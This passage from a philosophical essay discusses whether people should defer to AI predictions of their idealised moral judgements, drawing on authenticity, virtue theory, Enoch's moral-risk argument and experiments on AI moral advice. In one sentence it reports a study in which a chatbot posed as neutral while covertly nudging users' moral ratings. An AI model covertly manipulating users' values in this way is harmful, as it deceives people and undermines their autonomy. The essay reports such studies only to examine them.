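| Looks into it herself | 4.94 | 5.60 |

Participants thought that deferring made Eleanor less true to herself even when the question was about cooking, a result Brick had not predicted. But only moral deference took her average authenticity rating below the midpoint and lowered participants' opinion of her.

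The results lend qualified support to Mogensen's account of what people find troubling. Brick varied whether Eleanor deferred but did not separately vary how authentic Eleanor seemed, so participants who disliked the deferring Eleanor for another reason, such as laziness, might have marked her down on both scales. In addition, the Eleanor who defers about morality asks her friend "rather than thinking further", but the story about cooking contains no such phrase, so readers may have been reacting partly to her refusal to think. As Brick acknowledges, a single pair of topics may not represent attitudes to testimony in general.

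An earlier study by James Andow, which Brick discusses, suggests a different explanation. Its participants were less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony, perhaps because they expected more disagreement and deception about morality. Brick replies that people also disagree about how to cook meat, yet her participants did not hold it against Eleanor when she deferred about that. This is only tentative evidence against Andow's explanation, because few people expect their friends to deceive them about cooking.

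None of this shows that authenticity is worth having. Brick's doctoral thesis, *Recovering Authenticity* (2022), defends a "Rehabilitated Theory" of authenticity meant to answer objections to older versions of the idea. She uses it to explain both the problem with moral testimony and the widespread sense that people aren't entitled to judge an artwork they haven't encountered themselves. So Mogensen's sceptical conclusion does not automatically follow from his explanation.

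### Is the idealised belief already hers?

Brick's participants might have thought better of Eleanor if she had deferred to a prediction about herself, but Brick did not test this. The answer probably depends on what people mean by being true to oneself, and Brick considers several possible meanings.

One view of authenticity is that an authentic person stands apart from other people. On this view, a predictor does better than an app that gives everyone the same answers, because it bases its verdict for Eleanor on her own record. However, Brick sees little reason to want people's moral beliefs to differ.

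An authentic person also isn't a poser, meaning someone who passes off other people's opinions as the product of her own competence. Eleanor isn't posing if she tells her dinner guests that an AI predicts she would come to oppose eating meat, but she would be if she told them she had reached that conclusion by thinking hard about it. A predictor makes posing tempting, because "I would conclude this" is so close to "I have concluded this" that she might not notice the difference.

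On the view closest to Mogensen's account, an authentic person acts in accordance with her own moral sensibility. It then matters how her idealised self came to the belief. Suppose that Eleanor can't bear to see an animal in pain but has never connected this with the meat she eats. The belief that eating meat is wrong would fit her existing sensibility, and she may be committed to it before she realises. She doesn't yet hold the belief, but she would not be betraying who she is by adopting it.

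Suppose instead that Eleanor would care about animals at all only after spending months in slaughterhouses. The belief would then express the person she would become rather than the person she is. Similarly, a man who would have supported another football team if he had grown up in a different city isn't secretly a fan of that team. Rosati worries that an idealised self may be too remote to have authority. This objection is similar, but the complaint is that the belief isn't Eleanor's, however good her idealised self's judgement.

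It helps if Eleanor wants to become that person. Someone who regrets her indifference to animals may sincerely adopt a belief that she can't yet support with any feeling, and her wish to change is authentic even though she took the belief from an AI's prediction. But she needs to have that wish now. If she would approve of the change only after it had happened, her approval wouldn't show that the belief is true to the present Eleanor.

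Brick's data also give a reason not to rely on the feeling that a verdict is "really me". In both studies, participants who thought eating meat was wrong tended to rate Eleanor as truer to herself (correlations of 0.29 and 0.38). Earlier research had also found a link between people's own moral views and their judgements of authenticity. A vegetarian friend and a cattle farmer might therefore disagree about whether the AI had revealed the real Eleanor or talked her out of being herself. If Eleanor judges her own authenticity in a similar way, the verdict may feel like hers simply because she likes it.

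### Virtue and feeling

Howell's explanation is that deferred beliefs are largely isolated from a person's character. He starts from a broadly Aristotelian picture of virtue, in which a generous person is reliably motivated to give when it is appropriate, feels good about it, and has beliefs about giving that fit her motives and feelings. Each of these supports the others. Someone who gives because he is following Google Morals, and feels selfish regret each time, does the right thing without being generous.

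When Eleanor adopts a belief on the AI's word, she doesn't automatically get the feelings and motives that usually go with it. Howell gives the example of someone who knows little about opera and whose well-informed friend tells him that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work. He may sensibly believe the friend and still have no desire to listen to the opera. In the same way, Eleanor may believe that eating meat is wrong and have no inclination to stop.

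Her other beliefs may not adjust either. People usually develop a moral view by going back and forth between principles and cases and revising whichever seems less plausible. Eleanor can't easily do this with a verdict whose reasons she doesn't know. She might criticise a colleague's ham sandwich one day and take her nephew fishing the next, without noticing any tension. Howell says people whose moral views are disunified in this way appear to act and blame others at random, which makes them hard to trust.

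Needing to defer is sometimes also a sign of an existing fault in the person. Someone who must ask whether suffering is bad seems to lack more than information, since most people respond to suffering before they have any theory about it. A surgeon who can't decide between two deserving patients shows no such fault.

Howell doesn't claim that the resulting actions are wrong, which helps him answer an objection from Kant. Kant describes a man who has lost his sympathy for others because of his own sorrows but still helps them from duty. Kant says that the man's action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Howell can accept this. He claims only that it would be better if the man also felt sympathy, partly because it would make him more reliable.

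Fletcher points out that feelings are hard to acquire from someone else, because emotions such as anger and resentment respond to features that a person seems to find in their object. If a friend says only that her cousin did something immoral over the weekend, the listener has nothing to be angry about, because he doesn't know what the cousin did. Fletcher considers the strong claim that nobody can form moral feelings purely on someone's word, and the weaker claim that it is at least difficult. The weaker claim is enough to explain why a moral belief adopted by deference often seems half-hearted, and why a person who holds one may well abandon it when first tempted to act against it.

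Fileva thinks neither feeling nor virtue can explain why deference seems inappropriate. Someone may judge that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without being upset by it, and nobody objects to his judgement. A perfectly wise and virtuous person would have both good reasons and fitting emotions, but ordinary people often form moral beliefs with only one or the other. If that is acceptable, it is unclear why deference is different.

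These are good replies to anyone who thinks that deference is generally impermissible. They are less effective against Howell's more modest claim, because he could say that the man who feels nothing about the calamity falls short in one respect too.

This complaint may weaken the most of the three when the verdict is based on the person's own values. Howell treats integration as a matter of degree. He thinks derivative deference is less likely to leave someone incoherent, because the new belief suits the values and feelings she already has. The surgeon already cares about how long patients will live, so the choice of B fits her character even if she is too tired to see why. If Eleanor loves her dog, her feelings could easily extend to pigs once something draws her attention to the similarity.

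But a belief can suit Eleanor's character without yet being connected to it. She has to make the connection herself, by thinking about pigs or spending time with some. Once she has, her belief will probably no longer depend on the AI's word, and on Howell's definition she will have stopped deferring. If her idealised self acquired entirely new values in a slaughterhouse, she has no present feelings that the belief could connect with, even though she would have the right ones under other conditions.

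### When deferring becomes a habit

A single verdict about meat is unlikely to do much to anyone's character. Howell's example of a habitual user is Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his moral intuitions and has no patience for moral theory. Every time a moral issue comes up, he asks Google Morals and does what it says. Howell calls him reflective and responsible, given his low opinion of his own competence, and credits him with the virtue of wanting to get things right. But when Gary tells the truth or gives to charity, his actions don't come from honesty or generosity. (He can't defer about absolutely everything, since he must at least recognise which questions are moral ones.)

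Covaci argues that repeated deference displaces deliberation. Gary might otherwise have thought about each question he sends to the app. If he never tries to weigh a promise to a friend against the needs of a stranger, he also misses what he would have learned from his mistakes.

This leads to a worry about lost skill. Howell compares virtues to skills and says that nobody can acquire either by deference alone. A tennis player shows skill by reliably choosing and hitting the right shots, and a doctor who must constantly enter symptoms into a computer isn't using the skill that makes someone a good doctor. Skills usually need practice, so a surgeon who followed her system's advice for five years might find it hard to choose between patients if it broke down. She might also become worse at noticing when the system had overlooked something, just when she was relying on it most.

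One reply is that the danger is overstated, because most moral decisions never become questions that anyone would put to an AI. The surgeon must still use her own judgement to decide how to break bad news, whether to admit a small mistake, and when to defend a junior colleague. Many people also take a wise friend's advice on their hardest problems without losing the ability to handle everything else. Howell also accepts that children have to defer.

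The reply is persuasive about occasional use, which is all the surgeon's emergency requires. It is less persuasive about a device always within reach, because a friend, unlike the device, will eventually tire of being asked and tell Gary to think for himself. The comparison with children doesn't help much either. Howell suspects that deference plays a smaller part in moral development than it seems to, since parents shape children mainly by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other kinds. How much skill a regular user would lose is an empirical question, and probably depends on whether she stops thinking when she gets the verdict.

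Habitual deference might also harm other people. Fileva attributes the unease about deference to a view many people hold, at least in the West, that the search for moral truth is a joint project in which every competent adult has a duty to take part. When someone finds a widely accepted conclusion counterintuitive, everyone else has a reason to re-examine it. Even a very wise authority will miss perspectives that other people could supply, so a society does worse if its members habitually outsource their moral reasoning.

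Personal predictors would be better in this respect than a single Google Morals, because they would give different people different verdicts. But if millions of people used the same product, with the same list of relevant features and the same standard of idealisation, they would share its blind spots. They might also stop producing the fresh reactions that could reveal them.

### A record that stops growing

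Predictors may face a further problem if people rely on them heavily. A person who stops deliberating also stops supplying the evidence a predictor uses to estimate her idealised judgement. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the surgeon's system gives each extra dependant a weight of 0.3. She then has a child and comes to think that dependants matter more, so that a weight of 0.5 would now fit her own judgement. If she follows the system in every case, her choices will still reflect a weight of 0.3. The system's predictions will seem perfect because she does whatever it predicts, even though they no longer match her own judgement.

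Now suppose that she follows the system in most cases and decides the rest herself. Each year the designers retrain the system on that year's choices alone, and the new weight is the average of the weights behind those choices. If she decides one case in five herself, the weight rises to 0.34 after a year and to about 0.40 after three. If she decides one case in twenty, it reaches only about 0.33 after three years and takes more than thirteen years to get halfway from its starting value to 0.5.

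The designers could avoid some of this by leaving the choices in which she followed the system out of its training data. The remaining choices would be her own, but there would be few, and she might be making them with less practice than before. Alternatively, they could keep using the record from the years when she decided everything herself. That might work well if her values had not changed, but if they had, she would be deferring to an improved version of her former self, much as Howell's amnesiac defers to beliefs that may no longer suit him.

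Deliberation both reveals a person's values and helps to form them, because people often discover how much something matters to them, or decide how much it should, by struggling with a hard case. If Eleanor never struggles with one, there may be less for a predictor to learn and less for any procedure to idealise. The verdict would then depend more on the procedure and less on her, and derivative deference would gradually become foundational. If she asks the AI in ten years whether it is wrong to farm insects, the record it consults might consist mostly of verdicts it has already given her.

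## What people do when an AI gives moral advice

The worries about habitual deference matter only if an AI's verdicts influence people. Several experiments have measured how much AI advice changes people's moral judgements, and a few have investigated why. Most tested ordinary advice about a case, which is simpler than a prediction about the person being advised.

### Selling a laptop to an uncle

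*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in which UK participants judged everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

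In Study 1, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Whether they thought the adviser was a model or a philosopher made no significant difference, though they rated the philosopher as more reliable. The study had too few participants to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. Its results are compatible with a gap of about 10 points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of the advice.

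In Study 2, 490 people answered a dilemma about the laptop or a used car, tried out an assistant called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. During the tryout, AdviceAI gave some participants helpful responses and others nonsensical ones. For example, one participant with idle teammates was advised to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the nonsensical version 71 points lower for quality on a 100-point scale, yet selfish advice then moved both groups by the same amount, about 18 points towards the selfish option.

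Landes and colleagues report that answers changed by 18.5 points on average across Study 2. This average ignores the direction of each change, so it includes moves away from the advice. Their statistical model implies that altruistic advice produced a net shift of only 6 to 11 points, perhaps because many people already favoured the altruistic option and had less room to move. The researchers chose these two dilemmas because the advice had worked on them in Study 1, where it clearly worked on only three of the six. The results of Study 2 therefore probably overstate how much AI advice would move people on moral questions in general.

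### Advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

For Landes and colleagues, a person defers when she gives someone's testimony considerable weight as evidence. This definition is less demanding than Howell's, because a person can give weight to the AI's word and also to her own reasons. Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference. The first, which did not appear in Study 1 or Study 2, is that people follow an adviser more readily when they think well of it. The second is that people follow a recommendation given without reasons as readily as one supported by reasons.

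Study 3 tested for the second sign with 663 people. They all used the helpful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. Some participants read the sensible arguments from the earlier studies. Others read a recommendation without arguments, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make it equally long. The rest read absurd arguments, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

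| Reasons for the selfish option | Average change in participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Sensible | About 10 points towards it |
| None | 7 points towards it |
| Absurd | 7 points away from it |

The figure for sensible reasons is an estimate from the combined average that Landes and colleagues give for the top two groups. The difference between sensible reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does.

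Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reached a similar result in *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots make it more readily available.

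These results make some deference likely, but there is another explanation of Study 3. The sensible arguments added little to what participants already knew, since the difference between $200 and $300 is obvious and the neutral restatement repeated both prices. A bare recommendation might have led people to take the extra $100 more seriously, in which case they were responding to a reason rather than deferring. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need reasons that participants could not easily think of themselves, for instance that the uncle was planning to resell the laptop at a profit.

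Study 3 also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the change in answers may reflect second thoughts. The change was also modest, and participants who read the recommendation with sensible reasons or no reasons still favoured selling to the uncle on average. Most of them seem to have become less sure of their view without giving it up, which even the strict position that Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore would allow. Eleanor goes further by taking her whole view about meat from the AI.

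What the advice recommends may also matter. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff gave participants nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to follow moral rules against harming people reliably increased the number who chose to follow them, but advice to save the most lives had little effect. AI and human advice had similar influence here too.

If people respond to a recommendation more than to the argument for it, it matters a lot which recommendation they get. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o often refused to endorse sacrificing one person to save several when asked "Should I…?", but endorsed the sacrifice in 99 per cent of its answers when asked whether it was morally permissible. Two people with the same dilemma could therefore get different advice because they phrased the question differently.

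### What people notice about their own reliance

People seem to be poor judges of how much advice affects them. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80 per cent of participants in a 2023 experiment by Krügel and colleagues said the statements they had read did not influence their answers, although their answers tended to agree with those statements. Most participants in Landes and colleagues' Study 3 also said AdviceAI had not affected their answer, and rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their minds. This fits Brick's finding that people think less of someone who defers on moral questions.

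*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews. People who had worked through moral dilemmas alongside an AI described it as logically superior but lacking in empathy, and they did not regard it as a final authority. Some said they had tried to be more rational because of it, so it did influence them, though they might well deny that they had deferred to it.

The surgeon therefore can't rely on introspection to tell whether she agrees with the AI's choice of patient B or is merely deferring to it. If a hospital asked its surgeons how often they deferred, they would probably underestimate it.

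It is less clear how long the influence lasts. Landes and colleagues think the effects they observed may be short-lived. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports more durable effects after a chatbot discussed an immoral event with the user. Researchers instructed the chatbot to present itself as neutral while subtly pushing the user's rating of the event up if it was below 5 on a nine-point scale, and down if it was above 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time, so an experiment like this needs a comparison group that no chatbot tried to persuade.

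### Advice that people rate highly

People often think well of AI moral advice when they don't know where it comes from. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or was not wrong, with one in each pair written by GPT-4 and the other by a university student. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher in almost every respect, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once they knew that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict, possibly because it seemed *better* than what a person would write.

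*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the New York Times. He is a more demanding standard than introductory philosophy students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

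In ordinary use, people know that they are talking to an AI. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 642 participants and 20 dilemmas from the same column to test how much this matters. When people saw only a dilemma, they said they would prefer an AI's advice to a human expert's in 27 per cent of cases. Other participants read GPT-4's advice and Appiah's side by side and chose which was more useful. They chose GPT-4's in 47 per cent of cases when the sources were labelled and 54 per cent when they were not.

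Meincke and colleagues note that the rise from 27 to 47 per cent may partly reflect a change in the question, which first asked whose advice people would like and then which piece of advice was more useful. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is cleaner and shows a modest bias against AI. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found the same bias when people had to guess the source. Participants agreed less with moral judgements they believed an AI had made, whether or not it had. But in especially difficult cases they preferred the AI's justifications, largely without realising it.

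These ratings measure whether participants agree with the advice, not whether it is correct. This is true even when participants call a piece of advice "more correct", because no experiment had an independent list of right answers to compare it with. The headline in The Decoder is therefore misleading. Participants may also be judging the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the substance of the advice from its delivery.

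They also consulted academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, whose approval should count for more than a layperson's. The 11 experts who compared the two sources preferred GPT-4's advice 55.5 per cent of the time, but with so few experts, this result is compatible with a clear preference for either source.

High ratings are even weaker evidence when an AI is predicting someone's idealised judgement. Eleanor might find a report wise and well written even if it misdescribes what her idealised self would conclude. Ratings also don't seem to determine what people do, since participants in Landes and colleagues' study followed advice from an assistant they had just rated as terrible.

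### Random reports about a person's values

The kidney experiment by Chan and colleagues comes closer to testing a predictor, because participants received a report about themselves. The report was supposedly an AI's assessment of whether they cared more about patients' life expectancy or number of dependants, but the result was assigned at random. Participants then judged pairs of patients, and in every pair one patient would live longer and the other had more dependants.

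The table shows how often participants chose the patient who would live longer. Study 2 had 322 participants and Study 3 had 369. In Study 3, some participants read that the report came from a test by "expert psychologists".

| What participants read about themselves | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependants | 40% | 42% |
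| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | – | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependants | – | 42% |

On a poster about the project, Chan and colleagues present as their main finding that even fake AI feedback can influence people's moral judgements about kidneys. Their tests support this only weakly. The effect of the AI's life-expectancy report narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in Study 2 and missed it by more in Study 3. Reports about dependants had no detectable effect in either study. Only the psychologists' report about life expectancy had a clear effect, so the strongest evidence that a report about people's values can change their choices comes from a report they did not attribute to an AI.

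The report had no effect in an earlier study, in which 91 participants chose between ten pairs of patients, read the report, and then chose between the same pairs again. Chan and colleagues suggest that the participants may have already settled on a rule before reading it. If so, an experienced surgeon should be harder to influence than Eleanor, who has never worked out what she thinks about meat.

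Before choosing any patients, some participants in Study 2 also said whether the report was accurate. More than twice as many agreed with the report as disagreed, although it was random. Eleanor should therefore not give much weight to the feeling that a report describes her exactly.

Even a weak effect on people's choices makes a predictor harder to test. Suppose someone scored the fake AI by how often participants chose the kind of patient it said they cared more about. Its reports were random, so if they had no influence they would be right half the time. Taking the Study 2 percentages at face value, they were right 58 per cent of the time (the average of 56 per cent for life expectancy and 60 per cent for dependants). The fake AI would appear to predict participants' choices when it had only influenced them. In Study 3 it would score about 52 per cent, and the fake psychologists 59 per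 cent.

The surgeon faces this problem if she checks her system by reconsidering her disagreements with it the next day, because the prediction may have helped change her mind. She could avoid this by having the system record some predictions without showing them to her, and using only those for the check.

People may choose differently merely because they believe an AI has predicted their choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a person's payoff depends on what someone earlier predicted she would choose. Participants did not know what the prediction was, but they chose differently when they thought an AI had made it than when they thought it was random.

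### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests whether people defer to an AI's prediction of their own *idealised* judgement, and no published experiment seems to. The nearest may be *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), in which people completed a questionnaire about their values and then considered moral dilemmas with AI advice personalised to those values. That advice was based on what people already said they cared about, rather than on a prediction of what they would conclude if they were better informed or less biased.

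A direct test could start by asking people for their views on a moral question and how confident they are. It would then assign each of them at random to read one of the following before answering again:

- nothing;
- an AI recommends this option;
- an AI predicts that you will choose this option;
- an AI predicts that most people would choose this option if they were better informed and less biased;
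- an AI predicts that *you* would choose this option if you were better informed and less biased;
- the same prediction about you, with the reasons you would give.

The group that read nothing would show how much people change their minds anyway. Comparing the two predictions about better-informed judgement would show whether people care that the idealised self is their own. For Study 3, Landes and colleagues calculated that they needed 207 people in each group to detect a fairly small difference. Six groups of that size would total 1,242 people, and differences between such similar messages might well be smaller.

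The experiment should also test why people hold their new opinions. Landes and colleagues recruited people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. With the same consent, researchers could show some participants a prediction the AI had made about somebody else, and tell them so after they answered. Those who were deferring should tend to return to their original answer, while those who had seen a reason for the new one could keep it. Some people might keep it to seem consistent, so the researchers should also ask about new cases. For example, someone who now understands what is wrong with eating meat should be able to explain whether the same reasoning applies to mussels.

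Existing evidence is mixed on what such an experiment would find. AdviceAI's earlier nonsense did not make its advice any less persuasive, which suggests that people may respond to any reasonable-looking recommendation and pay little attention to whose judgement it supposedly represents. But participants in the kidney experiment responded much more strongly to random reports attributed to "expert psychologists" than to otherwise identical reports attributed to an AI. If the label "your better-informed self" carries similar prestige, it could strongly influence people's judgements even when the prediction is wrong.

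## When deferring is reasonable

People might follow an AI's moral verdict whether or not they should. Most pessimists accept that deferring is sometimes the right choice, at least in an emergency. David Enoch goes further and argues that a person can have a duty to defer.

### Enoch's argument from moral risk

In *A defense of moral deference* (2014), Enoch treats deference as a response to uncertainty about what is right. His reasoning has three steps:

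1. Other things being equal, a person ought to minimise the risk that she acts wrongly.
2. Sometimes she runs less risk by following another source's moral judgement than by following her own.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, she sometimes ought to defer.

The argument is most persuasive when a mistake would harm other people. If the surgeon knew that a colleague chose better than she did and still insisted on her own judgement, she would be risking a patient's life for the sake of her independence.

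Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference. His explanation is that moral judgements usually come with emotions about particular things, such as an animal's pain. Philosophers call concern for such things *de re*. Someone who stops eating meat only because an AI predicts she would judge it wrong has a *de dicto* concern to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Enoch thinks people feel the same unease about any opaque moral evidence. A predictor's bare verdict is opaque because it indicates that an act is wrong without showing why.

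The most damaging reply is to deny the first step. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) denies that moral recklessness is a wrong at all. He rejects an analogy with reckless driving, on which a driver who takes a blind bend too fast acts wrongly even if the road turns out to be empty, and someone who eats meat while suspecting that it is wrong would likewise be reckless even if it turned out to be permissible. The driver should worry about the people he might hit, but someone who worried about avoiding moral recklessness would have what Michael Smith calls a fetish, because she would care about her own rightness instead of the people or animals her act affects. Elizabeth Harman (2015) also rejects the view that a person's uncertainty about morality affects how she should act, although she finds the reasoning behind it attractive. If they are right, Eleanor should stop eating meat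 if it wrongfully harms animals, but she has no further duty to reduce her risk of being mistaken about that.

The surgeon consults the AI because she cares about both patients and is unsure how their needs compare, so the charge of fetishism doesn't fit her. It fits Eleanor better if she has no feeling for animals and only wants a clear conscience. But even then, someone who knows that her sympathies are unreliable needs another motive for when they fail. Weatherson's objection gives us a good reason not to want people to be moved *only* by the wish to avoid wrongdoing. Enoch could accept that, because the objection doesn't show that people should ignore a better judge.

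The first step needs an amendment, because some mistakes are worse than others. In the invented figures used earlier, the AI picks the wrong patient in 22 of 100 cases and the surgeon in 30. Suppose that 10 of the AI's mistakes are grave but only 5 of hers are. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a grave one as 10, the AI's mistakes total 112 and hers total 75. By deferring, she would make fewer mistakes, but they would be worse overall.

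### When nobody can fully check the judge

Enoch's argument requires the other source to be more reliable. A user may not know whether her predictor is, but she can estimate how often it is right. Suppose the surgeon is right 70 per cent of the time. She thinks the AI is right 78 per cent of the time if it works as intended, and 55 per cent if it has a serious undetected fault. If she considers these equally likely, she should expect it to be right 66.5 per cent of the time, so she should rely on herself. Deferring would reduce her risk of error only if she were more than about 65 per cent confident that the AI works as intended.

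Enoch's argument therefore weakens as doubt about the predictor grows. Doubt also changes what the argument recommends when there is time to check the predictor. At 3 a.m. the surgeon can only act on her estimate, but when she isn't rushed she can improve it, and a duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing would require her to check the system before she trusts it.

Eleanor may not need the AI to be more reliable than she is. Many people think that eating meat is wrong, and hardly anyone thinks that avoiding it is. If she wants to reduce her risk of wrongdoing, a moderate chance that eating meat is wrong gives her a reason to stop, and the AI's report only has to raise that chance. If the AI had instead reported that her idealised self would approve of eating meat, she would have no duty to eat it.

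This is caution rather than deference, because Eleanor could act on it without adopting the AI's view. But the surgeon has no safe option, since she must disappoint one patient or the other. And a person who avoided everything that anyone had seriously condemned could do very little, so the drawbacks of caution have to count as well.

### Moderate pessimism and Sreenivasan's reply

Howell and Crisp can accept that the surgeon should defer, because they think other considerations can outweigh the real defect in deference. Jonathan Knutzen's moderate pessimism bases the defect on ideals of practical agency, and someone can fall short of an ideal without doing anything wrong. We might hope that adults will work out for themselves how to live, and be a little disappointed in Eleanor when she doesn't, without thinking that she has wronged anyone. Deferring for one night hardly affects how well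 a tired surgeon lives up to such an ideal.

Covaci objects to repeated deference and thinks it is a mistake to look for the defect in single cases. She applies her objection to questions of prudence and taste as well as morality.

Gopal Sreenivasan argues that in some of these cases there is nothing to outweigh. In *A plea for moral deference* (2015), he wonders whether generosity requires him to pay a visiting cousin's hotel bill, or whether he may offer his own floor or a friend's couch instead. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she tells him that paying the bill would be excessive. She is right, and he believes her, but he can't see why it would be excessive.

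Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better not to need Gina's help. People who can answer moral questions for themselves can do so when no adviser is available, and they may have valuable understanding too. But if he can't understand the answer, he can only defer, guess or do nothing. None of these would give him understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to prefer one to another. Crisp would describe this as a trade-off, in which the value of understanding gives him some reason not to defer but the value of a correct answer outweighs it, whereas Sreenivasan thinks there is no such reason to outweigh.

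Sreenivasan then considers a version in which he could and should work out the answer himself, but defers to Gina instead. His mistake here is deciding not to think, and he would have made the same mistake if he had guessed. He concludes that the objection has nothing to do with deference as such.

The first half of this argument is convincing, and it fits the surgeon well. If she is too tired to see why B should come first, she loses no understanding by accepting the AI's verdict. The second half is less convincing. Someone who guesses knows she has only guessed, and may keep wondering. Eleanor has an answer from a source she trusts, so she can easily stop wondering. A readily available predictor may cause her not to think, and then the two decisions Sreenivasan separates are not independent in practice.

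### What to look for before deferring

A checked record matters most. The other conditions mainly concern how much harm a mistake would do or what is lost by deferring, and an AI's answer doesn't become correct because a mistake would do little harm. The record should be recent and come from questions like the one at hand. It should also cover a narrow enough range of questions to be informative. Sreenivasan points out that it is easier to be a reliable judge of generosity than of what is right all things considered, which involves every other virtue and the conflicts between them. Similarly, a system might be good at weighing years of life against dependants and very bad at deciding whether to tell a patient's family the truth.

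Even if the system has a good record, its verdict should stay the same under reasonable changes to the idealisation procedure. In the kidney example, the system named B when the designer removed the surgeon's liking for A, but named A when the designer also removed years of life as a consideration. If the surgeon considers both corrections reasonable, she has no single verdict to follow. The procedures also need to differ in ways that could affect the verdict, since versions of a system that use the same list of features will all omit any relevant feature that isn't on it.

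Deferring about what one's present values imply is easier to justify than deferring about which values to have. A person's past judgements are good evidence of what she would conclude from her present values, and she has a fair chance of recognising a mistake. If the prediction is that she would acquire a completely new value, none of her present values would alert her to an error. She therefore needs better evidence before deferring, but she will usually have weaker evidence, because it has to come mostly from how other people have changed.

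Urgency favours deferring because it makes the surgeon's own judgement worse and leaves her no time to read or ask a committee, even though it doesn't improve the prediction. The deadline has to be real, though. If a designer gives Eleanor thirty seconds to accept a verdict about meat, he has created the urgency himself and can't use it to justify her deference.

People should be slower to defer about things they can't undo, but only if waiting would keep their options open. Eleanor can go back to eating meat next month having lost very little, whereas someone who gives away her savings probably can't get them back. The surgeon's choice is irreversible too, but so is doing nothing, because the kidney would go to waste.

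High stakes for other people weaken the objections from understanding, autonomy and virtue. A patient shouldn't lose a kidney so that his surgeon can exercise her judgement. But he will also suffer if the AI is wrong, and he never chose it. High stakes should therefore make the surgeon care more about whether the answer is correct and less about reaching it herself, which favours deferring only if the AI has a better record than she does.

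It also helps if the person can look for the reasons afterwards. Her lack of understanding may then be temporary, and the search is a further check on the system. If the surgeon reads the charts the next day and can find no case for B, she has learned something important about the AI. A busy surgeon may not look, so a hospital could make the review part of the procedure.

### Acting on a verdict without believing it

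The surgeon must choose a patient before the kidney deteriorates, but she can give it to B as her best bet without deciding that night whether B had the stronger claim. If she also came to believe that B did, she might use that belief to decide about similar patients or to criticise a colleague who chose differently, and one mistaken prediction would then affect many decisions.

Eleanor can likewise stop eating meat without telling her friends that they should. She may even become more confident that eating meat is wrong, as far as the report supports that. But she has no deadline that would justify treating the question as settled.

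Acting on the AI's prediction without believing it can do as much harm as acting on it with belief. If a surgeon gives a kidney to patient B and patient A dies waiting for another, it makes no difference to A that she suspended judgement. It does affect what she can honestly tell his family. She shouldn't say that B had the stronger claim if she doesn't know that, but she can say that she followed a tested system and will review the decision.

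### Four cases

Two cases are harder than the surgeon's and Eleanor's. In the first, Miriam has been a pacifist for thirty years. She has turned down jobs with arms manufacturers, and most of her friends belong to the peace movement. An AI tells her that her idealised self would abandon pacifism. In the second, an AI predicts that most residents of a care home would object to eating meat if they were better informed and less biased. The manager takes meat off the menu without asking them.

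| | Surgeon at 3 a.m. | Eleanor | Miriam | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | High | None | None | None |
| Who suffers from a mistake | A patient | Animals, or Eleanor slightly | Miriam, and perhaps victims of war | Residents, or animals |
| Reversible? | No, whatever she does | Yes | Partly | Yes, but not by the residents |
| Kind of question | Mostly derivative | Unclear | Probably foundational | Varies by resident |
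| Do procedures agree? | The hospital can test this | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Checked record | Possible | None | None | None |
| Reasons afterwards | The next day | At any time | Perhaps only after new experiences | Only if the manager gives them |
| Reasonable response | Act on a tested system's verdict | Avoid meat for now and keep thinking | Keep the commitment and investigate | Ask the residents |

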